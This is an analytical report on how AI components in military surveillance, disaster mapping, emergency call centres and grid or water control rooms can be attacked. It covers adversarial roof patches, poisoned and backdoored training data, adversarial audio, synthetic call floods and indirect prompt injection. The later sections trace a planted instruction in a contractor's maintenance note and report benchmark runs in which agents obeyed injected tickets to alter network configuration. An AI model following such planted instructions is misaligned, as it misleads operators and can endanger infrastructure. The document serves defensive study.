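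Here $s_k(P)$ is the score of box $k$ when the pattern is in the image. $\mathrm{NPS}$ is large if the pattern contains colours that a printer can't reproduce, and $\mathrm{TV}$ is large if neighbouring points differ abruptly in colour. The weights $\delta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of these two terms. During the search, the researchers varied the pattern's size, angle, brightness and contrast so that it would work without perfect placement or printing.

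They tried two designs. One was an A0 sheet (1.19 by 0.84 metres) on the car's roof. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, so that a driver could park in the middle without touching the car's paint. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The table gives a stationary car's average score with the pattern divided by its average score without one, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

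| Car, pattern and light | Street, 40 m | Car park, 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| Grey, roof, sun | 0.251 | 0.509 |
| White, roof, sun | 0.285 | 0.746 |
| Grey, roof, shade | 0.255 | not tested |
| White, roof, shade | 0.197 | not tested |
| Blue, roof, shade | not tested | 0.208 |
| Grey, strips, sun | 0.429 | not tested |
| White, strips, sun | 0.748 | not tested |

A car that normally scores 0.9 would score 0.23 at a ratio of 0.251, well below the detector's threshold, but 0.67 at a ratio of 0.746, which the detector would still report. The roof patterns also worked on moving cars in the street, with ratios of 0.343 for the grey car and 0.286 for the white one.

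The attack seems to work less well from greater heights. In sunlight, the same two cars kept two to three times as much of their score at 60 metres as at 40. But the scene, the camera and the computed pattern also differed between the two heights, and the blue car's score fell almost to zero at 60 metres in the shade. Shade made the attack slightly more effective on the white car and made no difference for the grey one.

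Nobody tested the patterns in real bad weather, but Du and colleagues added simulated rain, snow, fog and other effects to the street images. With these effects, a roof pattern lowered the score by an average of 62% instead of 71%, and the strips lowered it by 71% instead of 81%. Including simulated weather in the search did not produce stronger patterns.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part of Du and colleagues' work with the same designs. Their outdoor figures match those of Du and colleagues, so the paper should not count as a second field test. They agree that simulating weather during the search does not help, but their results depend on the measure. Patterns trained on simulated weather lowered the objectness score less than the others on the whole. But they lowered mean average precision,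 which accounts for missed cars and false detections, more in every comparison, including those without weather.

### Do laboratory patches fail in the field?

Printed roof patterns cut the scores of real cars on the street by two thirds or more, so the claim sometimes made that these attacks fail outdoors is not true in general. But some of the effect was lost outdoors. The strips did better than the roof patterns in digital tests but worse on the real street. In the car park, digital roof patterns cut scores by 88% on average, while the printed one on the white car cut them by only 25%.

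Du and colleagues also had advantages that a real attacker might lack. They knew all the detector's parameters, and they computed each pattern from at least 500 photographs of the place where they would use it, taken from the same height as the test. An army hiding a lorry may not know which detector the enemy uses or where the drone will fly. Patterns made for one detector also don't always work against others. Du and colleagues mention earlier patterns against YOLOv2 that did not work well against its successor. But Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, put patterns around the target instead of on it and reported that they transferred well between several aerial detectors. Like the strips, these patterns exploit a detector's use of an object's surroundings, a weakness Guo and colleagues also found in damage models.

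Video also makes hiding harder. If a pattern hides a car in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of hiding it for a whole second at 25 frames a second is $0.9^{25}$, or about 7%. The real chance would be higher because frames in a video resemble each other, but a drone that circles for several minutes gets many different views of the car.

The outdoor evidence has a more basic gap, which is that the researchers filmed cars with computed patterns and cars with no pattern, but none with a random one. They therefore can't tell how much of the effect came from the computation rather than from covering most of the roof with paper. The digital tests suggest that covering the roof has a large effect. In Woo and Lee's street images, the detector had a mean average precision of 56% without patterns, 20% with random patterns on the roofs and 6% with computed ones. Woo and Lee attribute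 the fall mainly to the computed pattern, but random patterns produced over 70% of the same fall. Their other measure, the objectness score, supports them better, since random roof patterns cut it by 29% and computed ones by 73%.

The evidence for physical attacks is much weaker for satellites than for drones. Du and colleagues conclude that such attacks threaten models that process satellite images, but they tested only from heights of up to 60 metres. Images in the xBD dataset have pixels 0.3 to 0.8 metres across. Even with 0.3-metre pixels, the roof pattern would cover about four pixels by three and each strip would be narrower than one pixel, so most of the pattern would blur into an average colour.

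A satellite could probably resolve an adversarial pattern on a larger target, if the pattern were big enough. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) deals with patterns that hide aircraft, and an aircraft 40 metres long spans about 130 pixels at the same resolution. A warehouse roof would also be large enough. But the attacker would have to paint or print hundreds of square metres of the pattern, and an analyst who looked at the image might well find it suspicious.

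### Poisoned images and borrowed models

An attacker can also interfere long before a model goes into use. In the CSET primer *Hacking AI*, Lohn (2020) points out that an attacker might fool a spy drone without touching it, by making an educated guess about its machine-learning model, breaking into the company that designs it, or altering the public data that developers often start from. If the training data contains a backdoor with a physical trigger, such as a certain pattern on a roof, the attacker only has to display the trigger where the camera will see it.

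Developers of image models often reuse other people's models and data. Du and colleagues started their car detector from a model trained on everyday photographs, then trained it further on a public set of overhead car images. Lanier and colleagues started their building detector from a model trained on a collection of more than a million ordinary photographs. No developer checks that many images one by one. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) calls the xBD dataset the practical standard for damage assessment, so a corrupted copy could affect many models at once.

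*AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes what it calls the first test of a backdoor on satellite images. The backdoor, planted with false labels, worked on both land-use and road-quality data. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) extends backdoors to models that label every pixel, as many damage models do. Its method hides the trigger in the image so that people are unlikely to notice it, but an attacker would probably have to edit the image file to use such a faint trigger later.

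Lanier and colleagues tried a more realistic version of the attack, which mostly failed. Their attacker wanted to hide buildings in Shanghai but could not change labels. The attacker could only add patches to training images without buildings, hoping the model would learn to associate the patch with empty land. The researchers then put patches on buildings in the test images. The most effective variant reduced the model's accuracy to 89% of its normal level, and most variants hardly reduced it.

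Even the best figure may be due to chance. It came from a version with patches in 1% of the training images, and accuracy returned to 99% of normal when the researchers raised this to 10%. If the model had learned the backdoor, more poisoned examples should have made it stronger. One explanation Lanier and colleagues offer is that the model had no reason to learn the patch, because it could already see that those images contained no buildings. An attacker can avoid this problem by putting the patch on a building and labeling the image "empty", since only the patch can then explain the label. Lanier and colleagues also varied the patch from image to image, which may have made it harder to learn.

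Controlling the labels therefore seems far more useful to an attacker than being able to place objects where a satellite will photograph them. Agencies that need labels quickly after a disaster should be careful about who supplies them. If an agency asks online volunteers to mark damaged buildings, for instance, an attacker can sign up as one.

Recent work suggests that reusing models trained by others is riskier than it seemed. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes research showing that backdoors can enter through outsourced data, outsourced training and pretrained models that are later fine-tuned. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) helps explain why fine-tuning may not remove them. In a model that learns to match images with text, a backdoor can alter the internal representation of an image before anyone has chosen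 a task for the model. In *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), backdoors succeeded in several models that label individual pixels, including the general-purpose Segment Anything Model, and six existing defences gave only limited protection.

Developers can detect a tampered copy of a model by comparing its checksum, a short code computed from the whole file, with the one the original publisher gives. This doesn't help if the original was already poisoned. An armed force could label its own images and train a model from scratch, but it would lose much of the accuracy that makes borrowed models attractive.

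Sharing a model can also reveal where its training images came from. Lanier and colleagues trained a model on each of three cities, Rio, Shanghai and Las Vegas, and then tested every model on images from all three. Each model's error was lowest on the city it had trained on. An enemy who captured a drone's model and had images of the likely places could use the same method to guess which region its owners had been watching. Training on outlines instead of full images defeated this test for two of the three cities.

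### Why a decoy may be cheaper

An attacker has to compute a pattern to suit a particular detector, and may have to compute a new one whenever the enemy retrains it. A dummy vehicle works against any detector that recognizes the real vehicle. It also works on the human analyst who checks the detector's output, whereas an abstract poster on a car roof would attract the analyst's attention. Armies were already using decoys such as inflatable tanks in the Second World War.

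Decoys are useful even against a detector that never makes a mistake about shape. If an army has 10 missile launchers and puts out 40 convincing dummies, a detector may find all 50, but only one in five of its detections is a real launcher. The enemy must then examine every site more closely or risk wasting four missiles out of five. To get the same effect with computed patterns, the army would need to know the detector well enough to make it report launchers on empty ground, and a person looking at the image could still see that nothing was there.

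Hiding a vehicle under a tarpaulin or net is also cheap, and Woo and Lee's results with random patterns suggest that covering part of an object can defeat a detector without any computation. A computed pattern makes more sense when the attacker can't hide the whole object or wants it to keep looking normal to people. Each method must also work against other sensors. A sheet of paper does little to disguise a vehicle's heat or radar reflection, and a decoy that must imitate these costs more than a plywood one.

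Decoys could also corrupt later training. Lohn describes how an attacker might release harmless software that resembles a planned piece of malware, so that a machine-learning antivirus program learns to treat both as safe. Similarly, an army could park empty lorries under a distinctive kind of netting for months. If the enemy labels images of them as harmless and retrains its detector on those images, the detector may ignore the netting when it covers a real target.

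### What military research is trying to find out

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded two programmes on deceiving AI. It announced the first, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), in 2019. GARD supported research on why models can be deceived, how to defend them against many kinds of attack instead of one, and how to test those defences. Its most visible results are public tools, such as the Armory test platform, which let researchers try the same attacks on different defences. Researchers badly need such tests because later attacks have broken many published defences, but the tests don't show how a complete weapon system would behave.

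SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a newer programme, addresses this problem. It aims to create a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses, and have it test AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions. The team could answer questions that the car experiments left open, such as whether a pattern still works when the drone has a heat camera, circles the target and sends its video to an analyst. But armed forces have little reason to publish the weaknesses of equipment they are using, so outsiders may never see the most informative results.

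For military images, the redundancy that Lohn recommends could mean comparing ordinary video with radar or heat images, so that an attacker has to fool several sensors consistently. It's harder to say how much human oversight adds. Analysts use these models because they can't watch all the footage themselves, so they may check only what the detector reports, which would catch false targets but not hidden ones. To find hidden vehicles, they would also have to review some footage in which the detector found nothing.

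Relief agencies can check a damage map more easily because they can visit the buildings. Suppose a falsified map shows damage to 40% of the buildings in a district where the true figure is 10%. A team that inspects 50 buildings at random will typically find about five damaged, while the map implies about 20. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap. A sample this small won't catch a few altered damage grades, but it can expose falsification large enough to send aid to the wrong district.

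## Emergency calls and public reports

An emergency dispatcher may have only a minute or two to decide whether to send an ambulance, and often knows only what the caller says about the incident. Some call centres now use machine-learning components to listen to these calls or answer them. Relief organizations can use similar models to search social media for people who need help but have not called. Anyone can reach these components by phoning a call centre or posting a message, so an attacker doesn't have to break into a network.

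### What the components do

Transcription software turns a caller's speech into text during the call. In Norfolk, Virginia, call takers and supervisors can read live transcripts of 911 calls, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026). Translation software shows the caller's words in English. *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* (Elichai, 2025) presents this as a way to avoid waiting for a human interpreter, who costs $4 to $6 a minute. Elichai is the chief executive of Carbyne, which sells such software.

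Triage software suggests which calls need attention first. In Elichai's example, dozens of people report smoke in one neighbourhood. The software groups their calls as likely duplicates and gives priority to any that mention injuries or trapped people. Other systems look for a single condition. One in Copenhagen transcribes each call and passes the text to a classifier, which judges whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. It gives no reasons for its judgement, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*

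Voice agents hold spoken conversations with callers. Norfolk uses one on its non-emergency line to tell callers how to file a police report, where the storm shelters are and whether to evacuate. If a caller needs police or firefighters, the agent transfers the call to a person. Non-emergency lines can be busier than emergency lines. Salt Lake County's centre receives about 850,000 calls a year, about 600,000 of them non-emergencies, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

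Crisis-message classifiers sort social media posts during a disaster, when phone lines may be overloaded. A classifier might separate requests for rescue from news, prayers and offers of help, and pass the requests to a relief team.

### How widely call centres use them

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of US 911 centres are "using, piloting or evaluating" AI, based on answers from 740 emergency communications professionals. The share using it must be lower, because the 42% includes centres that are still comparing products. Intrado (2026), a supplier of 911 technology, says that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI, but that is a share of people, not centres, and might include people who only use a chatbot to draft emails.

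Figures for particular tools are lower. Elichai describes a 2025 survey of 1,379 call-centre staff in which one in four of those who had adopted AI used live transcription and 19% used translation. Another 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants.

Several large centres have since introduced voice agents. San Diego County's sheriff launched one in March 2026, according to Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls*. Norfolk followed in September, and Salt Lake County scheduled its launch for 4 December. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reports that one vendor, Aurelian, serves more than 60 agencies covering over 15 million residents. A flaw in a product used this widely could affect many centres at once.

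These agents already do a substantial share of the work. Norfolk's handles over 40% of non-emergency calls, its manager says in WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*. NTIA's *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025), a US government review, reports similar reductions of up to 40% at Jeffcom 911 in Colorado and an average of 36% in Monterey County, California.

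People still answer 911 calls in Norfolk and Salt Lake County. CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025) describes AI as a decision-support tool that centres are introducing gradually. The public may not know when a centre uses AI. Seattle's fire department analysed medical 911 calls with AI for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

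### A good model that changed little

A decision-support tool can help or harm only if it changes what the dispatcher does. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether one did so in a randomized trial in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. Their model analyzed emergency calls and recalculated every second the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. Early recognition matters because the dispatcher can then tell the caller how to start chest compressions.

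When the probability passed a threshold, the system assigned the call at random to one of two groups. For calls in one group, the dispatcher saw a conspicuous alert on the main screen. For calls in the other, the system recorded the alert but did not show it.

Among 169,049 calls, the model recognized 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests, and the dispatchers recognized 77.5%. But the model also raised many more false alarms. Only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' suspicions.

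Showing dispatchers the model's alerts made little difference. They recognized 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that chance could explain (P = .15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups, although the model's alert came about 20 seconds sooner. Dispatchers gave instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of cases with the alert and 61.9% without it.

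Blomberg and colleagues had planned their trial for a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert already recognized 90.5% of the cardiac arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. The rate was this high because the trial included only arrests that the model had detected, which were probably easier for people to recognize too. A rough calculation from the published numbers puts the alerts' effect between a loss of about 2 points and a gain of about 7, so they may have helped a little.

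Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. They had some reason not to, since more than four in five alerts were false. If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognized the 54 cardiac arrests they missed in the two groups, but they would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognized.

These results also suggest what an attacker could achieve by disabling the model. The dispatchers who saw no alerts, as would happen in such an attack, did almost as well as those who saw them. The model was also out of service for about a quarter of all calls during the trial, and the dispatchers handled those calls as usual. Training dispatchers to follow the alerts more often may save more lives, but it will also let an attacker who can suppress or trigger alerts do more harm.

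Speech recognition has improved since 2019, so the trial's accuracy figures are a poor guide to current models. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a more recent review, reports that dispatchers fail to recognize up to 25% of cardiac arrests in the first call, and identifies clear potential for machine learning. It cites an analysis of 108,607 past calls from Copenhagen. Analyzing past calls can measure a model's accuracy, but finding out whether dispatchers would act on its alerts requires a trial with working dispatchers.

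### Adversarial audio

Adversarial audio is an evasion attack on speech recognition. The attacker adds a faint sound to a recording so that a person hears the original words but the software transcribes something else. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, a survey by Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a patient who asks for medical help while the system records that all is well.

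A digital recording is a long list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second of speech. A five-second sentence therefore gives the attacker 80,000 values to adjust, far more than the toy alarm's 1,000 inputs. The attacker can look for the added sound $\delta$ that minimizes

$$\lVert \delta \rVert + c\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big),$$

where $x$ is the original recording, $f$ is the recognizer and $t$ is the sentence the attacker wants it to produce. The term $\ell$ is large when the recognizer's output is far from $t$, and $c$ sets the balance between a quiet sound and the desired transcript. One group of researchers also used auditory masking, which means that a loud sound can make a quieter one at a similar pitch inaudible.

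The table gives some of the results that Huynh and colleagues collected for attacks aimed at a particular transcript.

| Target | Attacker's access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech, a recognizer for whole sentences | White-box | 100% |
| Lingvo, a recognizer for whole sentences | White-box | 100% |
| DeepSpeech | Black-box | 35% |
| A small network that recognizes single words | Black-box | 87% |

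The two DeepSpeech results show that attacks are much more successful with access to the model's parameters. The 87% success rate for the black-box attack is not directly comparable, because that recognizer only had to choose between single words. In that experiment, 89% of human listeners still heard the original word.

A speech recognizer's vulnerability also depends on its type. In one study, an attack that took many small steps completely broke DeepSpeech2 but was impractical against a transformer, a newer kind of neural network. The study also found that attacks on one recognizer seldom worked on another, although an earlier attack computed for DeepSpeech2 had also fooled Google's voice system.

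All these experiments date from 2022 or earlier, and none of the nine attacks that Huynh and colleagues compare targeted an emergency call system. They also note that one of the most successful, the white-box attack on DeepSpeech, had not been tested with sound played through the air. Other researchers have tested attacks under more realistic conditions. *Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* (2022) lists several black-box attacks on commercial speech platforms, including Devil's Whisper, a physical attack on speech-recognition devices.

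Phone networks usually compress speech and remove very high and very low frequencies, which may spoil some adversarial audio. Some defences use similar processing to expose attacks. In one experiment, researchers filtered and compressed recordings to find the altered ones. They detected 91.2% of the altered recordings, and 93.5% of the recordings they flagged had been altered. But an attacker could account for the phone line's effects when searching for audio that works, much as Du and colleagues allowed for changes in brightness when they designed patterns for cars. Huynh and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about one such detection defence could fool both it and the recognizer.

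It is also unclear why a caller would use adversarial audio, since someone who wants to deceive a dispatcher can lie. Adversarial audio helps only if the attacker wants the transcript to differ from what people hear, for instance to mislead a supervisor who reads transcripts without listening to the calls. An attacker who wants to stop somebody else's call for help has to add sound to that person's call, either near the phone or on the line, and anyone who can tamper with the line could probably cut the call off instead.

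Translated calls are more exposed because a dispatcher who doesn't speak the caller's language may have only the translation to rely on, whereas one who does can hear that the transcript is wrong. This exposure was still limited in 2025, when 90% of centres in the survey that Elichai describes relied on human interpreters, but it will grow as centres replace interpreters with software.

Ordinary accuracy figures can hide the errors that matter most. Researchers usually measure a recognizer by its word error rate,

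$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of wrong, missing and added words, and $N$ is the number of words the speaker said. If a caller says 100 words, including "he's not breathing", and the software writes "he's now breathing", the error rate is only 1%. A centre that tests a transcription product should therefore count errors in words like "not", in addresses and in symptoms separately.

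### Synthetic callers and call flooding

An attacker can also keep real callers from getting through by flooding a call centre with false calls, known as telephony denial of service. In Carbyne's *Third Annual Pulse of 911 Report* (2025), 9% of the call-centre staff surveyed reported this or another cyberattack. The figure doesn't separate call flooding from other attacks or show whether any of the callers were synthetic. Intrado says AI now powers flooding attacks, but both companies sell emergency-call technology and benefit if centres worry about this.

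Synthetic voices could make floods of fake emergency calls harder to stop. A centre can block a recorded message once its staff recognize it. Software that generates speech can give each call a different voice and story, and can answer the dispatcher's questions.

The attacker doesn't need to occupy every line. Suppose a centre has 10 call takers, each call lasts two minutes on average, and 200 real calls arrive per hour at random times. In the standard model that planners use for call centres, the average wait is

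$$W = P\,\frac{s}{n-a},$$

where $n$ is the number of call takers, $s$ is the average length of a call, $a$ is the average number of call takers needed to handle the calls, and $P$ is the probability that a caller has to wait. With 200 calls per hour, $a$ is 6.7, $P$ is about 17% and the average wait is about six seconds. If the attacker adds 80 false calls per hour, $a$ rises to 9.3, $P$ to about 77% and the average wait to about 2 minutes 20 seconds. With 100 or more false calls per hour, the queue keeps growing until callers give up. A human hoaxer can make at most 30 two-minute calls per hour, so 80 would take at least three people working without a break. A computer could make them all.

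Voice agents would help against a flood of calls to the non-emergency line. San Diego County's agent can answer every call at once, and Aurelian's has handled as many as 300 simultaneous calls in training. A flood of fake questions about parking permits would therefore use some of the vendor's computing time but barely affect the dispatchers.

AI agents that answer non-emergency lines could pass false emergencies to 911 operators. San Diego County's agent can transfer callers to the queue for 911 operators, and Salt Lake County's centre says that its agent is "very sensitive" to any sign of an emergency. This sensitivity is sensible because some people in real danger call the wrong number, but it also means that a synthetic caller who describes a heart attack should soon reach a person. An agent that can answer hundreds of calls at once could also pass on hundreds of false emergencies, which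 busy staff would previously have slowed down. This risk is inferred from how the agents work, not from a recorded attack.

The agent could ask more questions before transferring a call, but a person with real chest pains would also have to answer them. A centre could instead put transferred calls in a separate queue during an attack and keep some staff free for callers who dialled 911 directly. Callers with real emergencies on the non-emergency line would still wait longer.

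Attackers could also exploit triage software with false calls. If an attacker makes 20 calls about smoke on one street, the software might group a real call from that street with the duplicates, particularly if the real caller leaves out the words that would raise its priority. An attacker could draw attention to an empty building by mentioning trapped children. A person handling the calls could make the same mistakes, but might notice that the 20 callers sounded odd or gave no details. Centres could test the software before a disaster by mixing invented calls with recordings of real ones.

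A synthetic call to a human dispatcher uses AI to carry out an attack. The call also attacks an AI system if it is meant to make a voice agent transfer it or make triage software rank it wrongly.

### Spoken instructions and altered web pages

A voice agent built on a language model may also be vulnerable to prompt injection through what the caller says. The agents in San Diego and Salt Lake counties can transfer calls and send texts, so a caller who manipulated one would mainly disrupt their own call. The risk would be greater if the agent could look up other people's reports or close an incident. Intrado says no AI system should be able to dispatch help or close an incident without a person's approval.

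An instruction spoken by a caller may also reach another model that later processes the call transcript to write a summary or look for patterns. Staff who rely on the summary may never have heard the call.

The agent's sources of information are perhaps a more serious weakness. Norfolk's officials prepared their agent with information from city websites and written procedures. Someone who altered the page that lists storm shelters might cause the agent to send callers to the wrong place, depending on when and how it picks up changes. A false address would be enough, without any hidden instruction. Residents who read the website would be misled too, but a caller can't see where the agent got its answer or when the page last changed. The city could protect against this by requiring a second person to approve any change to evacuation or shelter information, and by phoning the agent regularly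 to check its answers.

### False requests for help on social media

A crisis-message classifier's task is to recognize posts that ask for help, so someone who posts a false request for rescue doesn't need to craft an adversarial example. Adversarial training therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier correctly labels the post as a request for help even though there is no emergency.

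An example shows how much such posts could disrupt a relief team. Suppose people post 10,000 messages about a flood, of which 100 are real requests for rescue. A classifier finds 90 of these and wrongly flags 99 (1%) of the other messages. The team receives 189 messages, almost half of them real, and needs a little over six hours to check them at two minutes each. If an attacker then posts 1,000 invented requests and the classifier flags 900 of them, the team receives 1,089 messages, of which about 8% are real, and needs about 36 hours to check them. The classifier still finds the same 90 real requests, but the team may not get to them in time.

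A thousand copies of one message would be easy to detect, so an attacker would probably have a language model write different versions. The relief team could look for other signs, such as new accounts, missing photographs or a sudden burst of requests from a street where the water is low. Real requests can also show these signs. People sometimes open an account because they can't get through by phone, and a resident may know about rising water before the official gauge shows it.

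If the team also uses a model to remove rumours and spam, an attacker can reword a false request until it passes this filter, which is an ordinary evasion attack. Making the classifier overlook a real request is much harder, since the person in danger writes it. But some real requests will be hard to recognize even without an attacker. For example, a model trained mostly on explicit appeals might miss "water's on the stairs and gran can't climb", which doesn't contain the word "help".

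As with damage maps, an attacker could also join the volunteers who label training data, and mark real requests from one district as irrelevant.

### The Lancaster bridge picture

A single false picture can stop trains. After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook north-west England on the night of 3 December 2025, a picture spread on social media that seemed to show part of Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, in ruins. According to Luck's *Fake AI-generated image of damaged bridge causes rail disruption*, Network Rail, which runs the railway's infrastructure, learned of the picture at about 12.30 a.m. and stopped trains over the bridge while staff inspected it. They found no damage, and the line fully reopened at about 2 a.m. The closure affected 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025).

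The rail minister told Parliament later that month that the picture was AI-generated. *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS, said more cautiously that the picture's origin was unverified, that people suspected AI had been used, and that nobody had yet opened a formal investigation. Without knowing who made the picture or why, one can't tell whether it was a deliberate attack on the railway or a joke that spread.

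People saw the picture and decided to stop the trains, and no account of the incident mentions a model that it deceived. It isn't clear that the people believed it either. According to the minister's answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), Network Rail treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a call from a member of the public. If AI was involved, it was used to make the picture, so the case is not evidence of a weakness in any learned component.

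Stopping the trains was reasonable even if the staff thought the picture was probably false. If a train falling from the bridge would be 10,000 times as bad as the delay, stopping the trains is the better choice whenever the chance of serious damage is above 1 in 10,000. After an earthquake, a picture doesn't have to be very convincing to put the chance above that level.

For the same reason, software that detects AI-generated images might not have prevented the delay. Even if it had lowered the estimated chance of real damage from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, Network Rail would still have had to inspect the bridge. Direct evidence about the bridge is more useful. The minister said that Network Rail checks such reports against drivers' accounts, security cameras and structural monitoring systems while it sends staff to the site. A camera with a clear view of the bridge could show within minutes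 whether it was damaged, if the camera works in the dark and the attacker can't alter its pictures.

An attacker could cause more disruption by publishing fake pictures of 20 damaged bridges at once. Network Rail might not have enough staff nearby to inspect them all quickly, and would have to decide which lines to keep closed. It could reopen bridges with working cameras or sensors first and send its inspectors to the others. But if fake pictures became common, staff might begin to dismiss real ones too.

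## Language-model assistants in control rooms

Utilities and armed forces are trying language models on internal work, such as summarising alarms, searching manuals and planning operations. These assistants read text from contractors, suppliers and machines, so an attacker who can write some of that text may be able to influence them without access to the model or the control network.

### What the assistants do

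A grid control room may receive 1,000 alarms an hour during a flood of alarms, according to NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025). NLR, a US energy laboratory, is developing eGridGPT, which combines language models with grid simulations to help operators interpret alarms, automate outage studies and reduce the number of displays they watch. The laboratory, then named NREL, described its original report on eGridGPT as the first research on using language models for decisions in a grid control room.

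The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which balances electricity supply and demand for 80% of the state, agreed to pilot a commercial platform named Genie, starting with outage management, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). Genie's agents automate routine analyses and make recommendations to operators in real time. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the models run inside the vendor's data centres, where CAISO already keeps its data. This makes it harder for outsiders to query the models or steal the data, but it doesn't protect against text that someone has planted in the data.

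Other systems are still experimental. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes an exploratory prototype that finds where a power grid exceeds its limits and works out how to correct the problem. Researchers also use language models to write and test code for industrial controllers. CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, advise against using language models for safety decisions in operational technology.

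An emergency operations centre, where agencies coordinate their response to a disaster, has similar paperwork. An assistant there could condense hundreds of field reports into a briefing for the person in charge.

Military staffs are adopting language models too. In March 2025 the US Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project to use AI agents in military planning and wargaming. In December the Department of Defense gave its staff access to a version of Google's Gemini. Planted text is an unusually hard problem for military intelligence because analysts deliberately read what the enemy writes, including captured orders and intercepted messages. They can't simply refuse documents from unknown senders, the way a power company can.

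### A planted instruction, step by step

Suppose a water company lets an assistant search its maintenance records.

1. An attacker uses a contractor's account to file a note about pump 3. The note correctly reports a worn bearing, then adds a sentence telling any AI assistant to report that the pump needs no work.
2. The company's software splits the note into passages and stores them with thousands of others. For each passage it also stores a list of numbers that represents the meaning, so that it can later find passages on similar subjects.
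3. The next morning, an operator asks the assistant which pumps need attention.
4. The software converts the question into numbers as well and retrieves the five closest passages, one of which contains the planted sentence.
5. The software joins the assistant's standing instructions, the operator's question and the five passages into a single text and gives it to the model.
6. The model follows the planted sentence, and the operator reads that pump 3 needs no work.

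This is indirect prompt injection. The operator asked an innocent question, and the attacker never communicated directly with the assistant. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch of authority. The contractor had authority to report on the pump but not to direct the assistant, and the model does not reliably distinguish between these two kinds of authority.

The attack works only if the software retrieves the planted passage and the model then follows it. The chance of success for one question is therefore

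$$p = p_{\text{retrieve}} \times p_{\text{follow}}.$$

If the software retrieves the passage for 10% of questions and the model follows it in 20% of those cases, the attack works on 2% of questions. But the passage stays in the archive, so the risk accumulates. If each question has an independent 2% chance of producing a false answer, the chance of at least one in the next 100 questions is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%.

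### From reading to acting

If the assistant can only read and summarise, the operator in the example might leave a worn bearing in place until the pump fails, but might also notice the vibration or open the original note. An assistant that gives advice can do more damage because its advice may replace the operator's analysis. If it recommends running pump 3 at full speed while pump 4 is under repair, the operator would have to redo the assistant's analysis to find the mistake.

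An assistant with tools can act on an attacker's text before anyone reads it. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes a tampered work order that tells an agent to open a heavily loaded power line to clear a diagnostic code. The command is correctly formatted, so a program that checks only the format will accept it. Opening the line could overload others or cut off part of the grid. *AgentSys* (2026) adds that an attacker can plant the same instruction in many documents and affect many agents without contacting any of them.

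Controller code written by an assistant starts out as advice, since an engineer can review and test it. Once installed, it controls equipment without further involvement from the assistant, possibly for years. An instruction planted in a supplier's manual that the assistant reads could therefore affect the equipment long after someone has corrected the manual.

A command that a controller accepts may have no lasting physical effect. *PLCBench* (2026), which tests language-model agents as attackers against real controllers, notes that the control program may overwrite a changed value, or that the value may not affect the process. An experiment that counts only the agent's commands can therefore overstate the physical danger.

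### Tests on simulated infrastructure

The most direct test of planted text in operational documents is *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), which covers computer and communication networks. In each of its 80 scenarios, an agent handles a routine problem, such as a slow connection, and reads a ticket, log, chat message or manual that contains an attack. The agent then chooses one tool to use. Half the attacks crudely tell the agent to ignore policy or skip approval. The other half are more plausible and claim, for example, that a manager has approved a change or that an emergency requires it.

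Without a defence, three small open models chose an unsafe tool in 198 of 240 runs (82.5%). They tried to change the network's configuration in 186 of those runs and requested sensitive information about its layout in the other 12. Crude attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time and plausible ones 97.5%. The tools were simulated, so no equipment changed.

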